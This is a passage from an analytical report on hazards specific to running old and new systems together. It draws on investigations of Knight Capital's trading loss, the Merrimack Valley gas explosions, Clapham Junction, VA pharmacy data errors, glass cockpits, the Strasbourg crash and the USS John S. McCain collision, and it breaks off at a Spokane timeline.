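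The first sign came at about 8 a.m. that day, when orders for pre-market trading reached the router and an internal system began sending emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled." The system sent 97 of these emails to a group of staff before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not review them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent orders rapidly with no working counter to stop it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but that information never reached the router. According to the SEC's settlement announcement (2013), the router sent more than 4 million orders to fill 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in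 80 companies, and it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not have in 74 others. In 37 of these stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight's trades made up over half the volume.

Knight's staff searched for the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. A rollback is a sensible response to many software failures, but this one made things worse because it brought Power Peg back on those servers while orders were still arriving with the flag set to "yes". If the orders were spread evenly over the servers, the share that started Power Peg rose from one in eight to all of them.

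Each of the eight servers could run either the old code or the new. Any mix was harmless as long as no order carried the flag, but once flagged orders arrived, the system was safe only if all eight servers had the new code. Knight had it on seven, and the rollback removed it from those seven, leaving the old code on all eight. To return to the old state, Knight would also have had to stop the flagged orders. Disconnecting the router would have been simpler, but the SEC found that staff had no clear guidance on when to do that.

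Knight's failure could happen only while old and new code ran together. Under the old code alone, no order carried the flag that started Power Peg, and if all eight servers had received the new code, there would have been no Power Peg to start. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have averted the failure.

The test explains what set off the loss but not why it grew so large. The unwanted shares built up in an account whose $2 million limit was not linked to anything that could stop trading. Knight's positions grew that morning by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic limit might have triggered almost at once. Knight would have lacked that protection with any version of the router. It had already lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when a trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise. The SEC found that Knight responded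 with changes meant to prevent that exact problem, without checking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003, but the code could still send orders in 2012, so the changeover was unfinished nine years later.

### Gas regulators connected to an abandoned main

An old part can also do harm by feeding information to equipment that is still in use. On September 13, 2018, high-pressure gas entered the low-pressure pipes that served homes in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover, Massachusetts. Fires and explosions damaged 131 buildings, killed an 18-year-old man and sent 22 people to the hospital. Officials asked more than 50,000 residents to evacuate. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019) traces the cause to a pipe replacement by the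 local gas company, Columbia Gas of Massachusetts.

The area's cast-iron mains dated from the early 1900s. Gas reached them through 14 regulator stations, which lowered its pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about half a pound. Each station had two regulators in a row, the second as a backup for the first. Each regulator had a *sensing line*, a pipe that transmitted the main's pressure to it. When that pressure fell, the regulator opened further to let in more gas.

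In late 2016 the company finished laying a new plastic main along South Union Street in Lawrence and then connected it to the network. City paving restrictions delayed the rest of the work for more than a year. At the regulator station on Winthrop Avenue, the sensing lines still ran to the old main. This caused no trouble because the mains were connected, so the pressure in one was a good indication of the pressure in the other.

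On the day of the accident, a crew about half a mile away closed the valves between the two mains and cut the connecting pipe. The pressure dropped in the old main and in the sensing lines connected to it, so both regulators at Winthrop Avenue opened fully and let high-pressure gas into the network. The backup regulator did not prevent this because its sensing line also ran to the old main.

Crew members said they had confirmed that the pressure in the whole network was normal before they removed the connection. That reading could not have warned them, because the old main was still live when they took it. The danger depended on the order of two steps, moving the sensing lines and cutting off the old main:

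| | Old main still connected | Old main cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing lines on the old main | Safe (the situation from 2016 until the accident) | Regulators open fully |
| Sensing lines on the new main | Safe | Safe (the end state the company needed) |

Three of the four combinations are safe. The company had been in one of them for almost two years, which may have made the arrangement look more stable than it was.

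Columbia Gas's control center received its first high-pressure alarm at 4:04 p.m. but could only monitor the pressure, not change it. A technician reached Winthrop Avenue and turned the regulators down at about 4:30. At 5:19 the pressure at a house near the work site was still 2.5 pounds, about five times the normal level.

This was a hybrid-specific failure if the new system means the plastic main with the sensing lines attached to it, since neither main alone would have given the regulators a misleading reading. But the company's written plans did not include moving the lines, so any crew that followed them exactly would have caused the accident. If the new system means what those plans described, the failure looks like a defect in its design. The first definition fits the evidence better, because several people at the company knew that the lines had to move.

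In October 2016 the construction leader emailed the department that maintained the regulators and mentioned "eventually moving the static lines", another name for the sensing lines. The employee who received the email had left the company by the time of the accident. A contract inspector later said that he and the construction leader had agreed to discuss the move in more detail once the project was further along. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone wrote a work order or a formal plan for the move.

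The engineer who planned the work told investigators that he did not know whether his department had access to information about sensing lines. Six sets of records held some of this information, including valve books, old maps and diagrams that technicians kept in their vehicles. A supervisor called one set of old books "our bibles" and said they were sometimes more current than the new drawings, though staff were no longer supposed to have them.

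In a 2015 notice, the company had warned that a regulator cut off from its sensing line could overpressurize the network and lead to a catastrophe. But the precautions in the notice covered only digging within 25 feet of a regulator station, and the crew was more than 2,000 feet away.

The damage was so extensive because of a risk the old network carried even in normal operation. Homes on a low-pressure network have no regulator of their own, so a fault at one station can reach every customer. The NTSB named this lack of protection as a contributing factor. After the accident, the company removed the risk by installing a high-pressure system with a regulator at each meter.

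### A loose wire at Clapham Junction

The Clapham Junction rail crash is the simplest example of an old part that could still operate. On December 12, 1988, a crowded commuter train ran into the back of another standing in a cutting in south London, then veered into a third. The collision killed 35 people and injured nearly 500. *Investigation into the Clapham Junction Railway Accident* (Hidden, 1989), the report of the public inquiry, traced the crash to a signal that stayed clear when it should have turned red.

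British Rail was replacing the signals on the lines into Waterloo station. When the system detects a train on a particular stretch of track, a relay (an electrically operated switch) cuts the current that keeps the signal behind the train clear, and the signal turns red. New wiring in the relay room made one old wire redundant, and it should have been disconnected at both ends. A technician detached it from a relay but left the other end connected to a fuse, so it was still live. Ford reports in *A temporary wire left in place was the cause of the August accident*, an article in the magazine Modern Railways, that the technician was overtired and undertrained, and did not wrap the bare end in insulating tape.

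That was on Sunday, November 27. Two weeks later, on December 11, further work accidentally moved the wire and it made an electrical connection, according to the minister's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1989). Current could then flow around the relay that should have cut it, so a train on that stretch of track had no effect on the signal. The next morning, trains were running less than two minutes apart.

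The old circuit was safe with the wire, and the new one would have been safe without it, so the failure came from combining the two. Poor workmanship was also a cause, and it can happen in ordinary maintenance, but this mistake was possible only because there was an old wire to remove. The new equipment was sound, and Hidden released its supplier from the inquiry when the formal hearings opened because there was no question of the equipment having caused the accident.

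According to the minister, routine checks could and should have found the fault, but nobody checked the wiring. Somebody would have had to look at the wiring to find the fault. The wire was not yet touching anything on November 27, so the signal would probably have passed a test of whether it worked.

A similar mistake led to another collision on the same railway in 2017, at Waterloo station. Ford attributes it to a temporary wire left in place during signaling work. *Collision at London Waterloo* (2018), by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB), adds that the project had decided to secure a set of points (movable rails that direct trains) in the correct position, but nobody did so. The test still classes the failure as hybrid-specific, even though the wire belonged to neither the old system nor the new one, because it was there only for the changeover between them. The RAIB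 saw similarities to the Clapham crash and was concerned that the industry might be forgetting its lessons.

### Wrong drug codes in a shared database

The second mechanism occurs while both systems are supposed to be running, so it needs no leftover part. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has for years run its new health record system alongside the old one, VistA, and veterans can get treatment at centers using either. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (2024), a report by the VA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), examines what happened to these veterans' medication data.

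VA gives each medicine its own identifying number. When a doctor at a center on the new system prescribes a drug, the software sends that number to a national database. If a doctor at a center that still uses VistA later orders another drug for the same patient, VistA fetches the numbers from the database and checks the new drug against the patient's other medicines and allergies.

Oracle Health had made a coding error in the messages to the database. When VA's mail-order pharmacy processed a prescription together with at least one other, the database could receive the wrong number. The patient still got the right medicine, and the new system's record was still correct, but VistA was checking against a drug the patient was not taking.

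Suppose a patient takes a blood thinner from a center on the new system, and the database lists it as a skin cream. A doctor at a VistA center then orders a painkiller that is dangerous to take with the blood thinner. VistA compares the painkiller with the skin cream and gives no warning. The same kind of error can also produce a warning about a combination the patient isn't taking.

VA found the problem on March 31, 2023, when a clinician at a VistA center prescribed a drug and received an interaction alert that staff could see was wrong. They reported it, and VA traced the cause the same day. The wrong numbers had been going out for almost two and a half years, since the first center switched in October 2020. If most of the errors were missing warnings, that would help explain the delay, because staff are less likely to notice a missing warning than a false one.

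VA then found more errors in the same data link. Some prescriptions and allergies were missing from the database, some appeared twice, and some drugs that doctors had stopped were still listed as active. VA could not determine whose records were wrong, so it treated everyone with a prescription or allergy recorded at a center on the new system as at risk. By September 2023 that was about 250,000 people. About 190,000 had a prescription and 126,000 had an allergy, with 68,000 in both groups.

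This figure counts people who might have been exposed, not people harmed. Many of them may never have visited a VistA center, where the bad data could matter. About 120,000 patients still had the wrong drug numbers on record at the end of 2023, and about 67,000 of those had received care and prescriptions at a VistA center. VA did not know whether any of them had been harmed.

The coding error is hard to classify under the test because it was a defect in the new software, which Oracle Health fixed with an ordinary patch. The failure was still specific to hybrid operation, because the faulty messages would not have existed if every center had used VistA, and doctors would have relied on correct records if every center had used the new system.

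Other problems in the same investigation were defects of the new tool and would have happened without the old system. At the center in Columbus, Ohio, for example, nurses pressed a button marked "complete" when they finished reviewing a patient's medicines, but the button made the medication orders inactive. They unintentionally canceled more than 1,000 orders for nearly 550 patients.

VA's patient safety staff had listed six high-risk pharmacy problems in 2021, after the first center switched. Two concerned prescriptions carried over from VistA, which staff could not properly renew or refill in the new system. These two were specific to the period when both systems were in use. Another two concerned mismatches between the new medical record and pharmacists' dispensing software. The record and the software were both part of the new setup, so problems of this kind do not end when the old system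 goes.

The data errors also complicate using VistA centers as a comparison group. If errors in the shared database cause harm at VistA centers, their error rate rises too, and subtracting that rise makes the changeover look safer than it was. Suppose the changeover causes 10 more errors per 10,000 prescriptions at a center that switches, and 3 more at the VistA centers that treat some of its patients. The estimated effect would be 7 per 10,000, which understates the increase at the switching center and leaves out the increase at the VistA centers.

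### A missing prescription and a slow clean-up

VA OIG describes one patient whose care was affected by the bad data. The veteran had a brain injury that left the body unable to make enough cortisol, a hormone essential to life, and needed daily prednisone to replace it. In spring 2023 the veteran, who had been treated at Columbus, entered a residential program for post-traumatic stress at a VistA center.

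Four days before admission, a pharmacist reviewed the veteran's medicines using VistA's feature for data from other centers. The feature did not show the latest prednisone prescription, which was about a month old. A separate viewer that combined both records would have shown it. On the day of admission, a nurse practitioner reviewed the list again with the veteran, who had memory problems and did not know what some of the medicines were for. The veteran's spouse, who helped with the medicines at home, had not taken part in the pharmacist's review. The nurse practitioner did not order prednisone because it appeared to have ended at least three months earlier.

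On the fifth day the veteran became withdrawn, then angry, and felt faint. The veteran told a nurse the cause was a lack of prednisone, and the nurse replied that the drug was not on the list. The veteran found the prescription on a personal phone, staff called an ambulance, and an emergency room supplied the drug. The veteran returned to the program that evening.

This failure also required both systems to be running together, since either one alone would presumably have shown the prescription. It is unclear whether the wrong drug numbers caused it, because the prescription was missing altogether. The case does include one false interaction warning, which the nurse practitioner was right to override, but staff who see many false warnings may also start to dismiss true ones.

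Fixing the code took a week, but the patch of April 7, 2023, covered only new prescriptions and left the wrong numbers already in the database. VA asked Oracle Health to send corrected data, then withdrew the request in November 2023. Most VA prescriptions last no more than a year, so officials decided to let the remaining errors expire. VA later set August 2024 as the date when the last of these records would become inactive.

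Until then, VA told doctors at its VistA centers to check interactions by hand for patients who had been treated at a center on the new system. The instructions involved several steps and applied to 166 medical centers that had not changed their own software. VA OIG considered this level of vigilance unsustainable. It also found that VA had no process to confirm that frontline staff had received the instructions or were doing the checks.

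Patients did not hear about the risk for a long time. A VA review team drafted a letter that asked them to bring their medicines to appointments but did not mention that the data errors could harm them. The plan for sending it included no date or responsible person. When VA OIG asked in October 2023, a leader in Columbus said the center had taken no action because it was unclear whether the plan was final.

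VA agreed to all nine of VA OIG's recommendations. In November 2024 VA OIG closed the one on notifying patients, in February 2025 the one on correcting the data, and in May 2025 the one on reviewing patients for harm. Closing a recommendation means that VA OIG accepted the department's action. The closures do not show how many of the 67,000 patients, if any, had a harmful interaction that a correct check would have caught.

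### Paper and software in an English hospital

Split records do not always cause a failure specific to running old and new systems together. Ann Midson, a cancer patient, took two blood thinners at home after leaving an English hospital. Within the hospital, the emergency department kept records on paper and the wards used software. Outside it, her family doctor and her pharmacy had their own systems.

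The consultant stopped her injections in the hospital's software, but this did not cancel a repeat order the pharmacy already had from the week before. HSIB found that hospital, family doctors' and pharmacy systems could not reliably exchange this information. She went home on a Sunday, and not all English hospitals have ward pharmacists checking prescriptions seven days a week. She then had four contacts with health professionals, but nobody noticed that she was taking both drugs. HSIB thought the combination might have caused a bleed, but she was already seriously ill, and HSIB did not establish that the error shortened her life.

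The paper notes in the emergency department were part of the changeover, but the gap between the hospital and the pharmacy existed when everyone used paper. It would remain after every ward had software unless the hospital also connected its system to those outside. This helps to explain HSIB's view that the error could have happened with or without the electronic system, so it does not count as a failure that occurs only while old and new systems run together.

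The hospital's mix of paper and software may still have made the error more likely. *Report highlights electronic prescribing risks* (2019), a summary by MDDUS, a British organization that defends doctors in legal disputes, cites HSIB's finding that staff who switch between paper and digital records are more likely to miss crucial information.

### Why separate tests miss these failures

An organization normally tests whether a new system does its own job, and years of use have already shown that the old one does. The two can still be dangerous together, because neither the test nor that experience covers the period when one system can affect the other.

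Testing can show whether an old part left in place can still act, and it may take only a few tests. Knight's eight servers could have held 256 combinations of old and new code, but each handled its orders independently, so one flagged test order sent to each server would have revealed the one that was missed. Knight would have had to disconnect the router from the exchanges first, because a live test would have started Power Peg for real.

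Running the old and new parts together does not catch every problem either. The loose wire at Clapham was harmless until somebody disturbed it, and the gas regulators worked properly as long as the old main was connected. Staff therefore have to inspect the old part, or work out in advance what will still depend on it after the next step. Removing the old part altogether is safer than trusting that nothing will set it off, as Knight could have done by deleting Power Peg in 2003, when nobody needed it.

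When two record systems run together, a test of the link between them has to begin in one and end in the other. In testimony to Congress, VA's deputy inspector general explained that the original tests of the data link covered the path from the new system to the shared database (Case, 2024, *Statement of Deputy Inspector General David Case*). Nobody verified that the data was accurate when users at VistA centers opened it. A better test would have been to prescribe a drug at a center on the new system, order an interacting drug at a VistA center, and see whether the warning appeared.

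Even that might have missed the coding error, which occurred only when the mail-order pharmacy processed several prescriptions together. A tester who entered one drug for one imaginary patient would have seen a correct result. Checking a random sample of real records after go-live can catch errors in combinations that nobody thought to test. Suppose 1% of the records in the database are wrong and VA compares 100 randomly chosen records with the originals each week. The chance of finding at least one error in the first week is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Within four weeks it rises to about 98%, whereas the real error was not discovered for more than two years.

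These tests are also rare because the work is divided between teams. Each team tests its own system, and the connection between the two may be no team's responsibility. Columbia Gas held two formal reviews of its pipe project to look for conflicts and omissions in the plans before construction. The engineering and construction departments had to sign the review form. The department that looked after the sensing lines could sign but didn't have to, and its signature was missing from the forms for South Union Street.

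## Habits carried over from the old tool: aircraft cockpits and ship bridges

Habits that staff learned on an old system can cause trouble even after the organization has removed all the old equipment. Unlike the unused trading code that Knight Capital could have deleted, habits that a pilot has built over thousands of hours can't be deleted. Aircraft and ship accidents provide good evidence of how such habits affect the use of new equipment, because investigators reconstruct what each person saw, did and expected in the last minutes before the crash.

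### Negative transfer and mode confusion

*Negative transfer* happens when a habit learned on old equipment causes an error on new equipment. Suppose a woman who has always driven a manual car borrows an automatic. As she slows down for a junction, she stamps her left foot where the clutch would be in her own car, catches the edge of the brake pedal, and stops dead. She knows the car is an automatic, but her foot moves before she thinks about it.

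Mode confusion is a mistake about which setting a machine is in. Suppose the same driver is parked facing a wall, thinks she has moved the lever to reverse, and drives into the wall. Pressing the accelerator would have been correct if the car had been in reverse. She could have made this mistake even if she had never driven another car.

To tell the two apart, an investigator can ask whether someone who had never used the old equipment might have made the same mistake, and whether the operator would have acted differently if told the current setting. Some errors involve both problems. For example, an operator whose old machine had only one setting may not think to check the setting on a machine with five.

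The difference between negative transfer and mode confusion affects how long the danger lasts. Old habits weaken with practice, and eventually the organization hires people who never had them, so negative transfer is a risk of the transition period. It also counts as a hybrid-specific failure if "the new system alone" means the new system with staff who learned only on it. Mode confusion is a steady-state risk because it can last as long as the equipment has settings that are easy to mistake. Both differ from the gradual loss of manual skill through disuse.

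### Glass cockpits in light aircraft

In a *glass cockpit*, computer screens replace the round mechanical dials. Manufacturers of small propeller aircraft made this change within a few years, and by 2006 more than 90% of their new aircraft had screens. The NTSB tested whether the change had made flying safer and summarized the results in its *Safety Recommendation* (2010). The NTSB compared single-engine aircraft with screens and with dials, using the same makes and models built from 2002 to 2006 so that age differences would not distort the result.

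| | Glass cockpit | Conventional dials |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 5,516 | 2,848 |
| Accidents, 2002–2008 | 125 | 141 |
| Fatal accidents, 2002–2008 | 39 | 23 |
| Accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 3.71 | 3.77 |
| Fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, 2006–2007 | 1.03 | 0.43 |

The aircraft with screens had far fewer accidents per aircraft than those with dials, but their accidents were about twice as likely to be fatal. About 7 in every 1,000 aircraft with screens had a fatal accident, compared with 8 in every 1,000 with dials. Because the aircraft with screens flew fewer hours a year, the NTSB found that their fatal accident rate per flight hour was 2.4 times as high, while the total accident rates per flight hour were almost the same.

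Many pilots thought the explanation was the kind of flying. "The key is the mission," said Bruce Landsberg of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), quoted in AOPA's *NTSB studies glass cockpits and safety*. Flying schools used many of the aircraft with dials for lessons, which involve short flights and many landings. Accidents during takeoff and landing happen at low speed, so people usually survive them. Owners of aircraft with screens took longer trips and spent more time in cloud or poor visibility, where pilots rely on their instruments and accidents are more often fatal.

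The NTSB tested this by splitting the accidents by weather, time of day and purpose of flight. Flight Safety Foundation's *No Measurable Improvement* reports that the aircraft with screens had the higher fatal rate in good and bad weather, and by day and by night. Bad weather therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole gap. The two groups had equally low fatal rates on training flights, but the aircraft with screens had the higher rate on personal and business flights.

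Weather alone therefore does not account for the gap. But each comparison held only one factor constant, and a long night flight in cloud combines several. The fatal accident rates were also based on small numbers. The total accident rate was higher for aircraft with screens in 2006 and lower in 2007, so such figures can change easily.

Pilots who had accidents in aircraft with screens were older, held higher qualifications and had flown more hours than pilots who had accidents in aircraft with dials. The data did not include how much of that experience was with the particular display, so the NTSB could not tell whether the risk was a temporary spike among pilots new to screens or a lasting one.

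Plane & Pilot, a magazine for private pilots, objected that the flight hours came from a survey that only 24.7% of owners with dials and 33% of those with screens answered. The criticism is fair, but to produce the whole gap in fatal rates, the survey's estimate of one group's hours relative to the other's would have to be off by a factor of 2.4.

A stronger objection is that the comparison group, aircraft with dials, had an unusually low fatal accident rate. Trescott notes in *NTSB Glass Cockpit Safety Study Concludes Pilots Need More Training* that the rate for light aircraft in general was 1.18 per 100,000 hours in 2007. Aircraft with screens were close to that figure, while those with dials were at 0.43, probably because so many of them were used for lessons supervised by an instructor.

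One accident in the NTSB's study shows how knowledge of the old instruments can mislead pilots. An aircraft measures its speed with a small forward-facing tube, and on a panel of dials a blocked tube affects only the airspeed indicator. In April 2007, near Luna, New Mexico, a blocked tube on an aircraft with a glass cockpit removed the airspeed, altitude and rate of climb readings together. The display showed only a message that the air data computer had failed. A pilot who learned on dials would have no reason to connect the loss of all three readings with one blocked tube.

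### How much depends on the aircraft

*The Accident Record of Technologically Advanced Aircraft*, written by Kenny for AOPA's safety institute, covered a longer period. It counted US accidents from 2001 to 2010 among more than 20,000 propeller aircraft built from 1996 to 2010. Kenny suspected that the NTSB had compared fleets that differed in more than their screens, because the change to screens coincided with the arrival of fast new designs from manufacturers such as Cirrus. Aircraft with screens accounted for 86% of the new designs' time in service but only 22% of the established models', so any extra danger in the new designs would look like a danger of screens.

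Kenny therefore divided the aircraft into three categories. Low-powered trainers had the most accidents but the lowest fatal accident rate. More powerful models designed before 1980 had less than half as many accidents, but their fatal accident rate was no lower. Powerful designs from 1998 onward had a fatal accident rate more than 60% higher than that of the most comparable older models. Within each category, aircraft with screens and aircraft with dials differed very little, and among the older designs, those with screens had the lower fatal accident rate.

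This is better evidence than the NTSB's on the effect of screens, although Kenny had to use years in service because he had no figures for hours flown. If aircraft with screens flew fewer hours a year, as the NTSB found, his method would make them look safer than they were. He also could not identify most of the older aircraft whose owners had later installed screens, which makes the comparison less clear.

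In all three categories, however, aircraft with screens had more accidents during takeoffs, landings and abandoned landings. This is surprising, because pilots mostly look out of the window at those times. Negative transfer may be part of the reason. A pilot used to dials can read airspeed at a glance from the angle of a needle, while many screens show it as a number on a moving strip. Kenny's data do not show which pilots had learned on dials, so they cannot be used to test this explanation.

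### Airliners by generation and by age

Airliners have a much longer record. According to industry figures, jets had between 27 and 40 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959. Ten years later, the rate was below 2 for US and Canadian airlines and about 6 elsewhere.

Accident rates fell similarly after later designs were introduced. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2002) charts the rate of serious accidents for four generations of jets by years since introduction. The rates start high, on a scale that runs to 60 accidents per million departures, and fall steeply in the first few years. From 1992 to 2001, the newest generation averaged 1.5 accidents per million departures, even counting those in which nobody died and the aircraft was repairable.

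Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) gives the settled rates. It divides jets somewhat differently from Boeing and uses ten-year averages.

| Generation and first year of service | New in the cockpit | Latest fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (1952) | Dials and early autopilots | 2.45 |
| 2 (1964) | More elaborate autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
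| 3 (1980) | Screens and flight management computers | 0.14 |
| 4 (1988) | Electronic controls that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

Airbus starts each curve in the generation's tenth year, so the curves omit the early peak. The figures for the first two generations end decades ago, when few of those jets were still flying, and airports, training and air traffic control have improved since. Comparing generations 3 and 4 is fairer because both figures are for 2025, though different airlines may fly the two generations on different routes.

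Part of the early peak comes from the small number of flights. If a new type crashes once in its first 50,000 flights, its measured rate is 20 per million. A type with a true rate of 1.5 per million has about a 7% chance of at least one crash in that many flights. An earlier edition of Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents*, which runs to 2015, attributes the peaks at the start of its curves to the small number of flights. But chance alone would also give some generations unusually few early crashes, so it is unlikely to produce a peak in all of them.

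Some of the early jet accidents came from defects in the aircraft. Two de Havilland Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months of each other in 1954 because of metal fatigue, which more pilot practice would not have prevented. Other accidents may have involved habits. Weener, a Boeing safety engineer, noted in *Action Must Be Taken to Further Reduce the Current Accident Rate* (1992) that the piston aircraft that preceded jets had low landing speeds, needed less runway and were more forgiving to control. A captain who had learned when to slow down in those aircraft would start too late in a jet. Weener himself suggested that the early record could reflect older technology in a new operating environment.

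Time since introduction is also a poor measure of experience. First-generation jets had 27.2 accidents per million departures in 1992 to 2001, about 18 times the rate of the newest generation, although airlines had been flying them for more than 30 years. All five on Boeing's accident list for 2001 had their accidents in Africa or South America, four while landing and one after a go-around. Who flew these old jets and where probably mattered more than how long the type had existed. Boeing dropped the chart a few years later because so many other factors had shaped its curves that it had become misleading.

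Grouping by generation can also hide a new model's early accidents. Boeing's 737 MAX entered service in 2017, and two crashed within five months of each other in 2018 and 2019 after new flight control software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Airbus counts the MAX in generation 3, with aircraft dating back to 1980, so the two crashes only slightly raise the average for a very large group.

### Two meanings for one number at Strasbourg

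On the evening of January 20, 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 with 96 people aboard was approaching Strasbourg, France, in darkness and cloud. The A320 was the first fourth-generation airliner and had been in service for less than four years. The captain had flown about 8,800 hours, but only 162 on the A320, and his copilot had flown 61 on it.

A320 pilots set the autopilot's descent by turning a knob and reading the value in a small window. A button switched the window between two modes, flight path angle in degrees and rate of descent in hundreds of feet per minute. An angle of 3.3 degrees appeared as "-3.3", and a descent of 3,300 feet per minute appeared as "-33".

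The approach to Strasbourg required a descent angle of 3.3 degrees. At 150 knots, an aircraft on that path loses about 880 feet a minute. The A320 descended at about 3,300 feet a minute, nearly four times as fast, and hit a wooded ridge about a minute later. The crash killed 87 people.

The French commission of inquiry could not prove what the crew had done. It thought they had most likely left the autopilot in the wrong mode, or had misread or mis-set the value in the window. If they set "33" believing it meant 3.3 degrees, this was a clear case of mode confusion, and a pilot who had never flown another airliner could have made the same mistake.

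The confusing window explains how the descent began. The cockpit's other instruments showed the actual rate of descent, but the crew were busy lining the aircraft up with the runway. Air Inter had also not installed a ground proximity warning system, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets dangerously close to the ground, so the crew had one less chance to notice the descent.

### Experiments on pilots surprised by automation

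After a crash like Strasbourg, investigators have to guess what the pilots believed. Nadine Sarter and David Woods could ask pilots directly when they studied the flight management system, the computer that can fly most of an airliner's route. Woods later joined Dekker in criticizing the lists of tasks for people and machines.

In an experiment published in 1994, 20 airline pilots flew a simulated trip on which the computer would behave in ways that pilots often misunderstood. These events came from surveys, incident reports and observations of pilots in training. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but gaps in their knowledge appeared in unusual situations with little time, when they had to work out which mode the computer was in or predict what it would do next.

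Sarter and Woods called such moments *automation surprises* and attributed many of them to modes that change without a pilot's command. A simple autopilot stays in a mode until somebody presses a button, so a pilot can keep track of the mode by remembering the last button pressed. A flight management system may change modes on its own, for example when the aircraft reaches a chosen altitude, so the habit of remembering the last button leads to mode confusion.

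Sarter and Woods picked events that they expected to cause trouble, so their results do not measure how often pilots are confused on an ordinary flight. The results do show that someone can use a system competently for months without understanding parts of it. Their later simulator study found that surprises still occurred on the more advanced A320, where pilots seemed to have more opportunities to step in late or not at all, possibly because the aircraft did more by itself.

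### Touch-screen steering on USS John S. McCain

On August 21, 2017, the US Navy destroyer John S. McCain turned across the path of a tanker, the Alnic MC, in the busy Singapore Strait. The collision killed 10 sailors and injured 48. Longreads reports that the Navy had installed the ship's new touch-screen steering system so it would need fewer sailors on the bridge, and that nobody aboard, including the captain, really understood how to use it.

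The system let the crew transfer steering and engine power between consoles. Shortly before the collision, the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to manage both and ordered another sailor to take over the engines at the next console, the lee helm. Riviera, a maritime news site, reports that the crew unintentionally transferred the steering as well. When the helmsman's controls stopped responding, the helmsman reported a loss of steering, although the steering still worked from the other console.

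According to the Navy's own report, the transfer also centered the rudder. The ship had needed a few degrees of right rudder to stay on course, so it began to turn left. The captain ordered the crew to slow down. The touch screen could link the throttles for the two propeller shafts so that one control moved both, but they were not linked at that moment. The sailor slowed only the left shaft, which turned the ship further left. Within a few minutes, the crew had been wrong about which console was steering and then about whether the throttles were linked.

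Negative transfer may also have contributed. The Navy found that several sailors on watch were on loan from the cruiser Antietam, which had a significantly different steering system, and that they had not received enough training to make up for the difference. This finding does not establish whether an old habit guided any particular tap on the screen.

The NTSB's *Insufficient Training, Inadequate Bridge Operating Procedures, Lack of Operational Oversight* (2019) lists the main causes in its title. The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design made the operators' errors more likely and that the written procedures did not describe how to transfer control between consoles, according to findings reprinted in the boating magazine PassageMaker. A better-trained crew might have avoided the collision, but the Navy had not given its crew a correct written procedure to learn.

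### What practice improved and what needed redesign

Practice does not reliably remove mode confusion. When the researcher Earl Wiener surveyed Boeing 757 pilots in the 1980s, about 55% said the automation still surprised them after more than a year on the aircraft. Such surprises do not necessarily lead to accidents, and experienced pilots may recover from them sooner.

Since the 1990s, US rules have addressed the danger of a pilot's first weeks on a new aircraft type by requiring at least one of an airliner's two pilots to have 75 hours of regular airline flying on that type. This keeps two beginners from flying together, but the Strasbourg captain's 162 hours would probably have met the requirement.

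In 2010, NTSB chairman Deborah Hersman thought screens in light aircraft might improve safety as pilots gained experience. Kenny's results are consistent with that but do not establish it, because he did not follow individual pilots as they learned. The NTSB concluded that knowing one manufacturer's display was unlikely to help a pilot use another's. A software update can also change a display after a pilot has learned it, so pilots may go through the early, riskier period more than once.

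After Strasbourg, Airbus changed the window to show the rate of descent with four digits, so that pilots could no longer mistake "-3300" for "-3.3". This helped both new and experienced pilots, even when they were tired or busy. The Navy also redesigned its controls. The Washington Examiner's *Navy to remove touchscreen controls from destroyers* reports that the Navy planned to start replacing touch-screen throttles with physical ones in 2020, and that sailors it had surveyed preferred the physical ones. The positions of physical throttles show what each engine has been set to do.

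Ground proximity warnings alert pilots when a mistake, whatever its cause, brings the plane dangerously close to the ground. According to Weener, US airlines had several collisions with terrain a year until the government ordered them to install the system in 1975. The number then fell to zero and stayed there for years. But early versions gave many false warnings, so pilots got into the habit of checking their other instruments before pulling up, which can use up the few seconds they have. After manufacturers made the warnings much more reliable, this habit became dangerous. Weener therefore recommended retraining pilots as well as updating the equipment.

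## Safeguards lost with the old way of working

Some old habits cause errors on new equipment, but others had been preventing errors. For example, a doctor might take a paper X-ray request to the radiology desk, where the clerk can't read the patient's name and hands the form back, so the doctor corrects it on the spot. If the hospital then buys software that sends requests from the bedside, the doctor no longer has to walk to the desk, but the clerk's check is lost too. Nobody decided to remove that check, because no written procedure included it.

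Organizations often judge a new system against a list of what the old one does. Such a list covers the work staff do when all goes well. It may include "send X-ray requests", for example, but not a check that someone reads them on arrival. Unwritten checks can include an error message, a colleague who happens to look over the work, a phone call to confirm that something arrived, or enough spare time to read a chart twice. A new system can have every function on the list and still lack all of these checks.

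### Undelivered orders at Spokane

The VA medical center in Spokane lost a check of this kind when it became the first to replace VistA, as VA OIG's *The New Electronic Health Record's Unknown Queue* (2022) explains. In the new system, a doctor who ordered a test or an appointment chose a location from a drop-down list. The software could deliver the order only if Cerner (now Oracle Health) had matched that location to that type of order, but the list also included unmatched locations. If the doctor chose one, the software accepted the order as if it had gone through and put it in a holding list called the *unknown queue*, which hospital staff could not see. In VistA, a doctor who made the same mistake got a warning and could not sign the order.

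| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 24, 2020 | Spokane goes live |
| October 28, 2020 | A radiology technician reports lost orders |
| October 29, 2020 | Cerner's service desk finds more than 2,000 of them |
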